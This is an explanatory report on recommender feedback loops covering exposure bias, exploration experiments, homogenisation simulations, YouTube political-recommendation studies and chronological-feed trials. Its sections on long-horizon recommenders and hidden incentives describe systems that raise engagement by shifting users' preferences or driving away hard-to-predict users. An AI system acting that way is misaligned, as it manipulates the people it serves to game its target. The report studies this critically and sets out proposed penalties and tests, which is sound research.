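YouTube's 2016 system trained on all watches, including those that didn't come from its own recommendations. Someone might find a video through a search or a link on another website. If *r* is the chance that the recommender shows an item to a person, and *f* is the chance that a person it doesn't reach finds the item some other way, then

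chance that the person comes across it = r + (1 − r) × f

If the recommender has dropped item B, *r* is zero, but B can still collect new data. If *f* is one in a thousand, 1,000 people out of a million would find it.

A platform gets data from searches and outside links without using up any impressions. However, people who search for a video usually want it already, so their reactions can make it look more appealing than it would be to others. The method also provides little data about a new video by an unknown creator, because hardly anyone will search for it. Popular videos get most of the outside links and searches, so the extra data can strengthen popularity bias.

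Pinterest, where people collect images and products, uses a similar source. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *PinEqualizer* that many merchants send the company their past sales records. A product new to Pinterest can therefore start with evidence of how well it sold elsewhere.

### Showing items in order to learn about them

The remaining correction is to show some items that the model doesn't rate highest, which is called exploration. The two-item example uses its simplest form, a fixed share of impressions. The cost per impression is

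cost = share explored × (click rate of best item − click rate of explored item)

The drop in click rate is zero when A and B are equally good. If B's true rate were 2%, reserving 5% of impressions for it would lower the overall click rate by 0.05 × (10% − 2%) = 0.4 percentage points, from 10% to 9.6%.

A fixed share wastes impressions because it keeps going to B long after the system has learned B's click rate. It also can't cover a very large catalogue. Giving 500 impressions to each of 100 million new posts would take 50 billion.

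More selective methods explore where the system is most uncertain. Pinterest adds a bonus to an item's score that shrinks as the item collects impressions:

bonus = α/√(1 + β × impressions)

Suppose α is 0.1 and β is 0.05 (both invented). After the first round, A has 1,020 impressions, an estimate of about 10.1%, and a bonus of 1.4 percentage points. B still has 20 impressions and an estimate of 5%, but its bonus is 7.1 points. B's total of 12.1% is higher than A's 11.5%, so the system shows B again. If B then does badly, its bonus shrinks and the system goes back to showing A.

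This bonus depends only on the number of impressions, so it treats a new video on a familiar subject as no less uncertain than one unlike anything before it. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, used a different method in experiments at Google. For each candidate, their system draws a random score from a bell curve around the model's prediction and ranks by these draws. The curve is wider when the model is less certain:

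variance = σ² φᵀΣ⁻¹φ

φ is the list of numbers with which the network describes the person and the item just before its final prediction. The matrix Σ adds up the products of such lists over past training records, so the variance is small if the log contains many similar cases. In the simplest case, where φ is the number 1 for every record, the variance after *n* records is σ²/*n*. The Google model turned out to be more uncertain about newer and less popular videos, as one would hope.

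### What exploration costs and returns

An ordinary A/B test makes exploration look worse than it is. People in the test group see more unfamiliar items, including more that they don't like. When they discover a good video, the platform can also recommend it to the control group, which then benefits from the exploration without having to sit through the bad items.

Su and colleagues dealt with this by dividing both users and videos into groups. On one of the largest short-video platforms, each group of users could receive only videos from its own part of the catalogue. The system for one group reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos, while the system for the other did no deliberate exploration. Once a video had enough positive interactions, it was no longer eligible for the reserved slots and had to compete with the rest.

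The researchers then counted the videos that did well after this help ended. Exploration led to a 58.5% increase in the number that received more than 1,000 positive interactions within a week. The gains extended to bigger hits, as the numbers with more than 10,000, one million and ten million interactions each rose by about half over three months.

That doesn't yet show that viewers are better off. In another experiment, Su and colleagues randomly removed part of the catalogue for each person for four weeks. This lowered the number of satisfied daily users, people who a model predicts would report a satisfying experience if surveyed. The loss grew over time and was roughly proportional to the drop in the number of videos that did well. The researchers infer that more such videos would help, though they acknowledge that the benefit may level off. Losing videos may also hurt more than gaining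 the same number would help.

Two other tests provide more direct evidence. In the first, the system with random draws ran for six weeks on 0.3% of traffic. The number of satisfied daily users rose steadily, and people responded positively to 1.25% more topics. In the second, the researchers trained one model on data from a system that explored and another on data from a system that didn't, then used both without exploration. The model trained on the exploration data satisfied users more, and its advantage kept growing over three months.

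Su and colleagues say that exploration often reduces engagement in the short run, but they don't report by how much. *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) reports a test by Meta that measured both this loss and the benefit of exploration. Meta divided users of Facebook Watch, a video service, into four groups for four weeks. Two groups received exploratory videos in about 6% of impressions, and two received none. In each pair, one group had a model trained partly on exploration data, and the other had a model trained without it. Both models had the same amount of training data.

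The table compares three of the groups with people who had neither exploratory videos nor the data from them. A "strong connection" means that someone repeatedly engaged with the same creator.

| Group | Engagement | Strong connections with creators |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory videos only | −0.53% | +0.55% |
| Exploration data only | +0.28% | No significant change |
| Both | No significant change | +3.50% |

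Showing unfamiliar videos reduced engagement by 0.53%, and learning from the results recovered about half of that. The group with both changes had no measurable loss, so the gains from exploration roughly offset the lost engagement within a month. The number of people who came back did not change significantly.

Engagement falls only among users who see exploratory videos, but everyone who uses a model trained on the resulting data can get better recommendations. A platform could therefore show exploratory videos to a small group and improve the feed for everyone, although it would learn more slowly.

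### Corrections in use since 2025

Recent work has focused on new items, which suffer most from exposure bias because they have no history. In *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that choosing the best item for each person can miss the right audience for a new item. They added an item-side control to an exploration system at Google. In live tests, the control improved the targeting of new items and people's satisfaction with them, and the system needed less exploration to get the same result.

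In the fullest recent account, Gudmundsson and colleagues at Pinterest found that their models tended to predict too little engagement for new items and too much for old ones. They write that when a system severely underrates new items, it isn't enough to give extra weight to the few existing records or to correct for the old system's choices. The two-item example shows why, since copying B's 20 records 50 times produces 1,000 rows with the same 5% click rate.

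The engineers therefore changed several parts of the system. An item's past engagement predicts its future engagement so well that the ranking model relied too heavily on it. During training, they randomly hid some of these past counts, which forced the model to learn more from the image and the text. For a new item, they also combine a predicted engagement rate with the observed one:

estimate = (αN + e)/(N + n)

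Here α is the rate that a model predicts from the content, *e* is the number of engagements, *n* is the number of impressions, and *N* sets how much the prediction counts. If the model predicts 8% for item B and *N* is 50, B's estimate after one click in 20 impressions is (4 + 1)/70, or 7.1%, instead of 5%. Pinterest uses this estimate to choose which new items to explore, since it can't explore them all.

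The stage at which new items dropped out depended on the product. On one recommendation page, they reached the ranking stage about as often as older items, but most then ranked too low for anyone to see. In search, they were already missing at retrieval. On the recommendation page, improving the ranking model's inputs raised engagement with little-seen items by 18.5%, while the simple bonus raised it by 3.1%. Each figure is the sum of separate launches, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that better predictions can raise engagement with these items more than extra exploration can.

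Pinterest reports that impressions of new content have risen by 350% since 2024. To measure the value of new content, it compares two groups of users. One group sees nothing created after the start of the test. The other can see new content, but Pinterest removes an equal amount of content at random so that both groups have catalogues of the same size. The difference in successful sessions between the groups was 24% larger in 2025 than in 2024 in North America, and 49% larger elsewhere. These percentages are relative to the 2024 difference, so an advantage of 1% in North America would have become 1.24%.

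The growth may also have other causes, such as better or more timely new content, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections. Still, Pinterest limited how much each change could reduce overall engagement, and it reports that long-term gains in retention outweighed the short-term losses from exploration.

### A better estimate of the same target

All these methods aim to predict the chosen outcome more accurately, but they don't fix a poor choice of outcome. In the earlier three-video example, video A gets the most clicks, and video C brings the most minutes that viewers are glad they spent. If A had an unlucky start, an uncorrected system might show C by accident. Correcting the estimates would show that A has the highest click rate, so the system would show A instead and viewers would be worse off.

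Exploration can have the same effect. Pinterest stops exploring an item once it is confident that its engagement rate is below a threshold. If a platform applied this rule to clicks with a threshold of 5%, it would eventually stop exploring C, which gets clicks on only 3% of impressions, and keep A.

A platform with a better target needs these corrections too. Kuaishou's survey answers, for example, are also about videos that its system chose to show. If a model wrongly predicts that nobody will be satisfied with a video, the platform may never show it and so never collect the answers that would reveal the error.

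## Do feedback loops narrow what people see or change what they want?

A feedback loop distorts a platform's data and may also affect its users. Critics of recommenders often combine three separate claims about this effect on users. Homogenisation means that different people increasingly consume the same items. Narrowing means that each person consumes a smaller range of items. Preference shift means that what the system shows someone causes a lasting change in what they want.

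An invented example with two listeners shows why these claims need separate evidence.

| Ana listens to | Ben listens to | Genres per person | Genres in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz | Metal | 1 | 0 of 2 |
| Jazz, pop | Metal, pop | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Jazz, metal, pop | Jazz, metal, pop | 3 | 3 of 3 |

Suppose Ana listens only to jazz and Ben only to metal. A recommender that adds pop for both of them broadens each person's range but makes them more alike. If they both start with all three genres instead, a recommender that leaves Ana with only jazz and Ben with only metal narrows their ranges and makes them less alike. Their preferences need not have changed in either case, because they might return to their old habits as soon as the recommendations stop.

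The last column is the Jaccard index, the number of things two people have in common divided by the number that at least one of them has. Researchers often use it to measure homogenisation.

### A simulation with fixed tastes

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 people who each consumed one item per round for 100 rounds, and never the same item twice. Ten new items arrived in each round. Every item had a fixed true value for each person, who could see about 98% of that value in advance. People then chose the item with the highest

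known value × rank^(−0.8)

where rank is the item's place in the recommended list. An item in tenth place keeps only about 16% of its value in this formula. Someone would therefore choose it over the top item only if they valued it more than six times as much. The researchers report that their results also held for other versions of this rule.

They compared six recommenders. Four used popularity, item attributes, social connections or matrix factorisation. A fifth ranked items at random, and the sixth, the "ideal" recommender, ranked them by their true value to each person. The ideal recommender was the benchmark because people with similar tastes should consume some of the same items even when the recommendations are perfect.

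The researchers paired each person with the one most similar to them according to the recommender, then compared the pair's Jaccard index with its value under ideal recommendations. When they trained the recommenders only once, halfway through, pairs became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained the recommenders every round, all but the random one made pairs more alike than the ideal recommender did. The excess grew with each round, without a matching gain in value for users.

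The effect also appeared among people with little in common. When the researchers paired people at random, the popularity recommender made them most alike. Recommending by item attributes had the smallest effect, but it still made people more alike than ideal recommendations did.

In the simulation, people who lost the most value compared with the ideal tended to be the most homogenised. Chaney and colleagues suggest that a recommender that summarises everyone's tastes in a few numbers may serve people with unusual tastes badly, by pushing them towards what the majority likes. This correlation between lost value and homogenisation doesn't establish that one causes the other.

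Tastes are fixed in this model, so only people's behaviour becomes more alike. In a preliminary test, weighting the data to correct for the recommender's influence raised the value people received and made their behaviour less alike.

### More individual variety, less collective variety

In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used data on about a million real Amazon purchases by 2,191 people. The simulation treated each of the 1,561 product categories in the data as a single item. They set up the model with six months of purchases, then simulated two years of shopping, retraining the recommender every month.

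For each purchase, a simulated shopper followed the recommender with probability η and otherwise chose alone. When following the recommender, the shopper picked from a list of 20 categories. Otherwise, the shopper picked from a set in which 40% of the options were popular with everyone, 40% came from the shopper's own history and 20% were new to the shopper. The researchers varied η from 0 (always choosing alone) to 1 (always following the recommender).

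They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly across categories and approaches 1 when nearly all of them fall in one. As η rose from 0 to 1, the average person's Gini coefficient fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender, which means individual purchases became more evenly spread. But for most recommenders, the combined purchases of all shoppers became more concentrated in a few categories.

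When everyone followed LightGCN, a recommender that uses the network of links between shoppers and products, it recommended only the 20 most popular categories. Each person's purchases spread more evenly, but everyone bought from the same short list. The average similarity between shoppers rose by up to 110%, and collective variety fell by up to 28%.

By contrast, NeuMF, a neural network and the most accurate of the seven recommenders tested, reduced the similarity between shoppers by up to 33%. It also increased individual variety the most. When people always followed it, collective variety was about the same as when they chose alone. Whether retraining on people's past choices makes them more alike therefore depends on the recommender. Shoppers who bought few items changed little with either of these two recommenders.

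### How the measure affects the answer

The Gini coefficient for one person covers only the categories that person has bought from, so it measures how evenly they spread their purchases and not how many categories they use. For example, someone who makes ten purchases in each of two categories has a coefficient of 0, while someone who makes 11 purchases in one category and one in each of nine others has a coefficient of 0.45. By this measure, the person who bought from two categories has more variety than the person who bought from ten.

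Barlacchi and colleagues claim that the feedback loop increases the variety of what each person buys, but they also write that this apparent rise mostly reflects repeated purchases of a few popular items. Counting categories per person could produce a different result.

The results also depend on what recommendations are compared with. Barlacchi and colleagues compared them with the choices simulated people made alone, from options drawn largely from their own history. A recommender can easily add variety for people who would otherwise keep buying the same things. Chaney and colleagues compared their recommenders with ideal recommendations, so they counted only similarity that people's tastes didn't justify. Their model couldn't show people consuming fewer distinct items, because everyone consumed exactly one new item per round.

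The result can also depend on what counts as an item. If two people switch from different brands of coffee to the same one, comparing the products they buy will show them becoming more alike, but comparing the product categories will show no change.

### When interests run to extremes

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let a simulated person's interests change with each recommendation. They represent interest in an item by a number μ (mu), which can be positive or negative. The chance of a click is

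P(click) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ))

A click then adds δ (delta) to μ, and a showing without a click subtracts δ. If δ is positive, clicking makes the person more interested and ignoring the item makes them less interested.

Suppose a person's interest in an item, μ, starts at 1, and each showing raises it by δ = 0.01 if they click and lowers it by 0.01 if they don't. The chance of a click is initially about 73%, so the average change per showing is 0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27), or about +0.005. As interest grows, clicks become more likely and interest grows faster. If μ starts at −1, the average change is about −0.005, and the person comes to dislike the item more and more. Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate if they can move arbitrarily far from where they started.

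In the main simulation, the system showed five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Unless the system chose items at random, the person's strongest interests and the items they saw both quickly narrowed to the five that the loop reinforced most. Interests changed fastest when the system had information on how strongly each item reinforced itself and picked the strongest, which also maximised clicks in the long run.

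The researchers then tested ways to slow this down. A system that explored items it hadn't shown before changed interests more slowly than one that had exact data on the person's current interests and always showed the top items. Adding a little random noise to the second system sped up the change, because it helped the system find items that reinforced themselves more strongly. Adding more noise slowed the change again.

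Exploration alone can't stop interests from running to extremes if the catalogue never grows. With a fixed number of items, the system must keep showing at least one of them forever. A growing catalogue lets the system limit how often it shows each item. In the simulation, the catalogue started with 100 items and grew to

100 + 5 × tᵍ

where *t* is the number of steps and *g* sets the speed of growth. After 10,000 steps, *g* = 0.5 gives 600 items and *g* = 1 gives 50,100. Random recommendations and the strongest exploration method held interests in check with 600 items, although there was still a slight upward trend with the exploration method. A weaker exploration method needed the faster growth. Systems that always chose the top items pushed interests to extremes at either speed.

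The constant supply of new posts on large platforms may be less reassuring than it seems, because the model treats interest in each item as independent of interest in the others. If someone is instead interested in a whole topic, such as celebrity scandals, a new video on that topic reinforces the same interest. The growth that matters would then be in the number of topics, which increases much more slowly than the number of posts.

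### Boredom works against narrowing

Whether interests run to extremes depends on how people respond to repetition. Jiang and colleagues also study a simpler rule without chance:

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

If *k* is positive, interest moves away from a resting level of −b/k. If *k* is between −2 and 0, interest returns to that level. Suppose the resting level is 1 and a person starts at 3. After 20 showings, their interest is about 14.5 if *k* is 0.1 and about 1.2 if *k* is −0.1.

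Boredom corresponds to a negative *k*, at least while interest is above the resting level. Someone who has just watched five videos about bread may want a sixth less than they wanted the first, even if they enjoyed them all. Engagement with bread videos then falls, and a system that tracks engagement may recommend something else.

Boredom can also occur in the click model when δ is negative, because each click then reduces interest. Jiang and colleagues drew δ at random from values between −0.01 and 0.01, so about half of their items had a negative δ. Under their rule, interest goes to one extreme or the other in the long run only for items with a positive δ, although they write that this happens for every item. A negative δ pulls interest back towards zero.

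Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, cite evidence that people quickly tire of highly similar recommendations. Their own model instead assumes that people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike:

new preference ∝ p + η(p · q)q

Here *p* is a list of numbers describing the person's tastes, *q* describes the item, and the dot product p · q measures how much the person likes it. η now sets how quickly tastes change. The symbol ∝ means the model rescales the result to length 1.

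Suppose someone mildly likes a type of video, with a dot product of 0.2, and η is 0.1. If the system shows them that video every time, their liking rises to about 0.47 after 10 showings and 0.81 after 20. If they start at −0.2, it falls to about −0.81 after 20 showings. A recommender can therefore pick anything the person likes slightly and keep showing it until they like it strongly, so it needs little information about what they like best.

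Dean and Morgenstern also designed a recommender that mixes items so that their effects on a person's tastes roughly cancel out. This works if the system knows the person's initial preferences and the catalogue is varied enough. The same person may become more interested in some subjects and tired of others, and neither assumption about repetition is enough to determine what happens on a particular platform.

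### Real shoppers, listeners and film viewers

Studies of real people have also produced conflicting results. Barlacchi and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar on an online shop, where recommendations based on similar shoppers' behaviour increased variety for individual shoppers but reduced it for shoppers as a group. Barlacchi and colleagues also cite research on Spotify that associates recommendations with less varied listening.

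Both results could be right. A shop's recommendations may help customers discover products they didn't know existed, while a music service's may make it easy to keep playing familiar styles. The effect again depends on what people would do without recommendations, since they might search widely or return to old favourites.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the films recommended to users of MovieLens, a film-rating site, became less varied over time, as did the films these users rated. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) reports that people who followed the recommendations nevertheless had a positive experience. Narrowing isn't necessarily harmful, because it can mean that a system has learned what someone enjoys. This evidence doesn't show how much people's viewing would have narrowed without recommendations.

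### What YouTube recommended to 527 people

If someone watches more conservative videos each month, YouTube may be recommending more of them, or the person may be picking them from a varied selection. Researchers can separate these causes with bots that choose videos by a fixed rule, but ordinary bots don't have a real person's watch history.

Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes a study that combined YouTube users' real histories with fixed rules for what they clicked. In autumn 2020, the researchers recruited 527 users and asked them to install a browser extension that recorded their recommendations. Each person started from a video randomly assigned from a set of 25, some political and some about music, games or sport. For 20 steps, they then had to click the recommendation in the same position each time, such as the third.

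To estimate each video's political leaning, the researchers used YouTube links from 1,230 political communities on Reddit. They assumed that a video shared mostly in conservative communities was likely to be conservative. They then trained a language model to predict the leaning of other videos from their titles, tags and descriptions.

The researchers looked for three patterns: echo chambers, where recommendations cluster around a person's own politics; rabbit holes, where recommendations become narrower and more extreme with each step; and bias, where everyone's recommendations move in the same direction.

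| Pattern | Result |
|---|---|
| Echo chamber | Statistically significant but very small, with a large overlap between liberals and conservatives |
| Rabbit hole | 14 of 527 people, or about 3% |
| Bias | A moderate shift towards conservative videos for everyone, larger than the echo-chamber effect |

The recommendations became only slightly less politically varied over the 20 steps. The researchers counted someone as being in a rabbit hole if their recommendations were both narrow and more extreme than 95% of all recommendations in the study. Even 3% of YouTube's audience would be a very large number of people, but a study of 527 recruits can't provide a precise estimate for the whole platform. The study also can't show whether the shift towards conservative videos came from the recommender or from the mix of videos on YouTube.

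Fixed clicking rules isolate what the system does with a person's existing history, but they remove an important part of the feedback loop, in which someone picks a slightly more extreme video and the system recommends more like it. Brookings mentions research on Facebook that found varied political content in people's recommendations, but also found that people consistently clicked on content that matched their views. A study with fixed clicks would miss this kind of narrowing.

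The participants' recommendations also started from viewing histories that YouTube had already influenced. If years of recommendations had narrowed someone's viewing, 20 more clicks might show little further change. The study is good evidence against rapid rabbit holes for most people in 2020, but much weaker evidence about slow changes or about YouTube's recommender today.

### Bots with a real person's history

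Counterfactual bots can help separate a person's choices from the recommender's influence. Two bots first build the same history by watching the videos a real person watched over several weeks, in the same order. One bot then continues with the person's later choices, while the other always clicks on the top recommendation.

If the bot copying the person goes on to watch much more partisan content than the bot that only follows recommendations, the person must have chosen more partisan videos than the recommender would have led them to by default. If the bot that only follows recommendations watches more, the recommendations lead to more partisan content than the person's own choices do.

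This design uses real history, which ordinary bots lack. Unlike the study with recruited users, it also compares the recommender with the person's actual choices. But the person made those choices from a page that YouTube had arranged, so the comparison doesn't show what the person would have watched without a recommender. A bot also has no tastes, so it can't show whether following the recommendations would change what a person wants.

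### Why a long horizon can reward changing people

Most recommenders are myopic, meaning they predict a person's immediate response to an item. A long-horizon system instead tries to maximise the total response over many recommendations. Engineers usually train such systems with reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and learns which ones lead to more reward over time.

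Optimizing for clicks or watch time over a long period can help people. A music app might recommend an unfamiliar album that someone will enjoy only after several listens. But the same target can reward a system for changing what people want. A hypothetical user shown mostly celebrity gossip might dislike it at first and later find it hard to ignore.

| Feed | Clicks per week, weeks 1–4 | Clicks per week, weeks 5–12 | Total after 4 weeks | Total after 12 weeks |
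|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current mix | 20 | 20 | 80 | 240 |
| Mostly gossip | 15 | 30 | 60 | 300 |

A system that maximizes clicks over four weeks would keep the current mix, but over 12 weeks it would choose gossip. It would change the person's tastes without being programmed to, because the extra clicks count toward its target however it gets them.

Making someone more predictable can also increase engagement. Suppose a person wants football on half of their visits and cooking on the other half, and the system can't predict which they will want on a given visit. If it shows one video per visit, it will match what they want about half the time. If the person comes to want football on every visit, the system can match what they want every time.

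*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives other reasons why some preferences lead to more engagement than others. A platform may have more content for one interest than for another, and people with strong preferences may engage more than those with mild ones. This creates an incentive to change what people want, but a real system may not find or follow a strategy that does so. Its data would have to show enough of the effect, and the effect would have to be large enough to outweigh the engagement lost early on.

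### A long-horizon test on YouTube

Google researchers tested a long-horizon target on YouTube in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019). They developed a method called SlateQ for pages that show several items at once. Choosing ten videos from 1,000 candidates gives more than 10²³ possible sets, or slates, which is too many for a system to learn the value of each.

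SlateQ learns the long-term value of each item instead. It assumes that the person picks at most one item at a time and that what follows depends on the item they picked. The value of a slate is then

value of slate = Σᵢ P(person picks i) × long-term value of i

An item's long-term value includes the engagement it brings now and the engagement that follows, with later engagement counting for less. Suppose someone is shown a slate of two items, with a 50% chance of picking a clip worth 6 minutes now and 4 later, and a 30% chance of picking a tutorial worth 5 minutes now and 15 later. The slate is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 11 minutes. A system that counted only immediate viewing would value the slate at 4.5 minutes and rate the clip above the tutorial.

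Researchers tested SlateQ in a live experiment on the YouTube homepage and reported that it significantly improved user engagement compared with myopic recommendations. SlateQ also used engagement as its reward, so this result doesn't show whether it served people better or changed their preferences.

The test shows that a long-horizon target can work on a very large platform, but it doesn't show that YouTube later used this system for everyone. The test's design also limited how far ahead the system could plan. The live version estimated an item's long-term value from data produced by the existing recommender, then made one round of improvement. Ie and colleagues mainly discuss value within a single session, which gives a system much less time to change someone's tastes than a year-long target would. They note that their method could use longer horizons, but that very long ones often cause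 problems for reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always mean a long horizon. Kuaishou's OneRec, for example, uses it with a score for one person's response to one video.

### Estimating preference shifts before launch

Carroll and colleagues propose that platforms estimate how a new recommender would change people's preferences before releasing it. They describe a person's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, uₜ, and an item as another list, xₜ. The person's engagement with the item is the dot product:

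engagement = uₜ · xₜ

A system that counts only this engagement doesn't distinguish between finding something a person already likes and changing the person to like what it shows. The researchers therefore also score the same item by preferences they consider safer:

shift penalty = Σₜ (uₜ · xₜ − uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ · xₜ)

Suppose a person starts out caring only about cooking, and the feed leads them to care only about gossip. A gossip video then scores 1 by their current preferences and 0 by their original ones. The difference of 1 is a warning that the system may be getting engagement by changing what the person wants.

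Deciding which preferences are safe is the hard part. The researchers use two standards. The first is the person's initial preferences, but under this standard every change is suspect, including changes the person would welcome. The second is how preferences would develop if the person saw random items. The researchers call this "natural" change, but a random feed is an unusual environment, and on a large platform it would consist mostly of things the person doesn't care about.

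They tested the idea on simulated people whose preferences moved towards whatever they expected to see, because that made the feed more enjoyable. The table shows total engagement for three recommenders, scored by each set of preferences. The penalised version counts all three scores equally in its target.

| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
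| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but the items people chose had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. It had moved most people's preferences into one small region. The myopic recommender also changed preferences, though less strongly, so a short horizon doesn't guarantee that preferences stay the same. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got only 8% less engagement than the myopic one and did much better by both of the other standards. Some improvement was expected, since it was trained on those standards.

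A real platform can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to infer them from which items people saw and which they chose. They then used the network to simulate how people would respond to a new recommender. It correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one but overestimated the unpenalised one's performance. For an unpenalised long-horizon recommender trained on these simulated responses, the network estimated a combined score of 7.17, while the true score was 3.36.

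The method also needs a good model of how people choose. Suppose a person clicks on more gossip after a month. They may want it more, or the feed may offer little else. The network can separate these explanations only if it has a record of what the feed offered and a good model of how the person chooses among options. Carroll and colleagues found that estimates held up under some errors in this model, but real people may depart from it in other ways.

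The researchers designed the setting so that a long-horizon system would benefit from changing users' preferences. Their results show that this incentive can produce large shifts in preferences in that setting, but they don't establish that it does so on real platforms.

### Hidden incentives in training

A platform might try to avoid this problem by using only myopic recommenders. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, argue that this may not be enough, because the way engineers train and select models can reward long-term effects that the models themselves don't take into account.

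A recommender designed to predict clicks can become more accurate by predicting its existing audience better, or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. The audience can change because individuals develop new interests, or because people who are hard to predict leave. If moderates stop using a news app and only committed partisans remain, its predictions may improve even though no individual's preferences have changed.

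Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when it exists but the learning method doesn't act on it. A myopic recommender would get better results later if it made its audience more predictable, but it learns only from immediate results, so the incentive stays hidden.

One experiment used a simple game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gains half a point in the current round but loses one point in the next. A program that maximizes only its score in the current round should therefore defect every time, and programs trained in the usual way did so.

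The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many programs at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A program that happened to cooperate in the previous round has a higher score at selection, so it is less likely to be replaced. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Selecting among short-sighted programs had produced behaviour that increased long-term reward, although the reward for each round was the same.

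Q-learning, a standard method, also led to persistent cooperation in three of five runs, even without the selection used in population-based training and with a reward for only the current round. In some periods the program cooperated most of the time, so most of its data on cooperating came from rounds that followed cooperation, and it overestimated the value of that choice.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Whenever it put a topic at the top, readers became more interested in that topic, and those who liked the top article became more likely to return. With population-based training, predictions improved faster and readers' interests changed faster and further. Among systems with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way also changed readers' interests more at the same level of accuracy. The researchers built the shift in interests into the simulation, so the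 experiment shows only that selection through population-based training can amplify it.

The proposed fix moves each program between copies of the environment. If a program improves future conditions, another program gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the first one. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well in the news simulation.

A similar effect could occur when platforms use A/B tests to choose between recommenders. Suppose one version slowly makes people more interested in gossip. If the same people use that version for months, their extra clicks count in its favour, and the company may launch it without knowing why it won. A two-week test would leave less time for such changes. Krueger and colleagues didn't test for this effect in A/B tests.

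### Evidence of preference shift in the field

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative preference shift occurs in practice. In 2025, Lankireddy and colleagues still called the effect of reinforcement-learning recommenders on people's preferences unclear. The claim that deployed systems gain engagement by changing what people want therefore rests on theory and simulations, and no field study has confirmed it.

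Researchers have evidence on related questions. Lankireddy and colleagues cite work by Adomavicius and colleagues on how the ratings shown with recommended items affect people's preferences when they consume those items, and a study by Porcaro and colleagues of how music recommendations affect listening over time. A rating's influence in the moment is different from a lasting change in taste, and a change in listening habits may last only as long as the recommendations do.

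A platform could test for preference shift by randomly assigning people to a myopic or a long-horizon recommender for six months, then giving both groups the same feed. If their choices soon became similar, the recommenders had mainly changed what people saw. If the groups kept choosing different things from the same options, their preferences had probably changed, though some of the difference could be habit. The platform would also have to follow people who left, since a recommender that drives some people away can appear to have changed the tastes of those who remain.

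Such a test still wouldn't show whether the change was bad for people. Lankireddy and colleagues give the example of someone who discovers her new favourite album through a recommender. She now wants something she didn't want before, and she may be glad of it.

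## What happens when engagement ranking is switched off or altered?

Researchers have changed thousands of people's feeds for weeks or months and recorded what those people did, saw and thought. Some experiments replaced the platform's ranking with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. Others kept the ranking but hid or moved certain kinds of post.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

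The best-known trial ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting users to either the platform's usual ranking or a chronological feed. Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023) reports a sample of 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

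The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that people with the usual ranking spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average American user, while people with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The participants were therefore unusually heavy users, and the chronological feed cut their time on the platform by about 21% (1.37/1.73 = 0.79). People with the chronological feed spent some of that time on other apps. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that they spent 36% more time on TikTok (about 2.2 extra hours over the whole study) and 20% more on YouTube (about 5.6 extra hours).

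The chronological feed also changed what people saw.

| Type of content | Average share of feeds | Change with the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political, Facebook | 13.5% | +15.2% |
| Political, Instagram | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources, Facebook | 2.6% | +68.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources, Instagram | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil, Facebook | 3.2% | −43% |
| Uncivil, Instagram | 1.6% | No decrease |

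These changes are in each category's share of the feed, and people also spent less time reading it. If the number of posts they saw on Facebook fell in proportion to their time there, they still saw about a third more posts from untrustworthy sources in total (0.79 × 1.688 = 1.33) and fewer than half as many uncivil posts.

After three months, the two groups didn't differ significantly in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. The project's academic leaders, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, suggested that three months may be too short to change attitudes, that the platforms had already been part of people's lives for years, or that people get much of their information elsewhere.

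### A ranking that changed during the trial

The trial compared the chronological feed with Facebook's usual ranking, but Meta was changing that ranking at the time. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, meant to push down untrustworthy news after the election. Using a different Meta dataset, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021.

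Untrustworthy sources made up 2.6% of the usual Facebook feed and about 4.4% of the chronological one, which is 69% more. If the emergency changes cut the usual feed's share by 24%, it would have been about 3.4% without them, and the chronological feed would have had 28% more untrustworthy content than the usual feed. This rough correction removes nearly half of the gap, but it is probably too large, since the changes were in effect for only a little over half of the trial.

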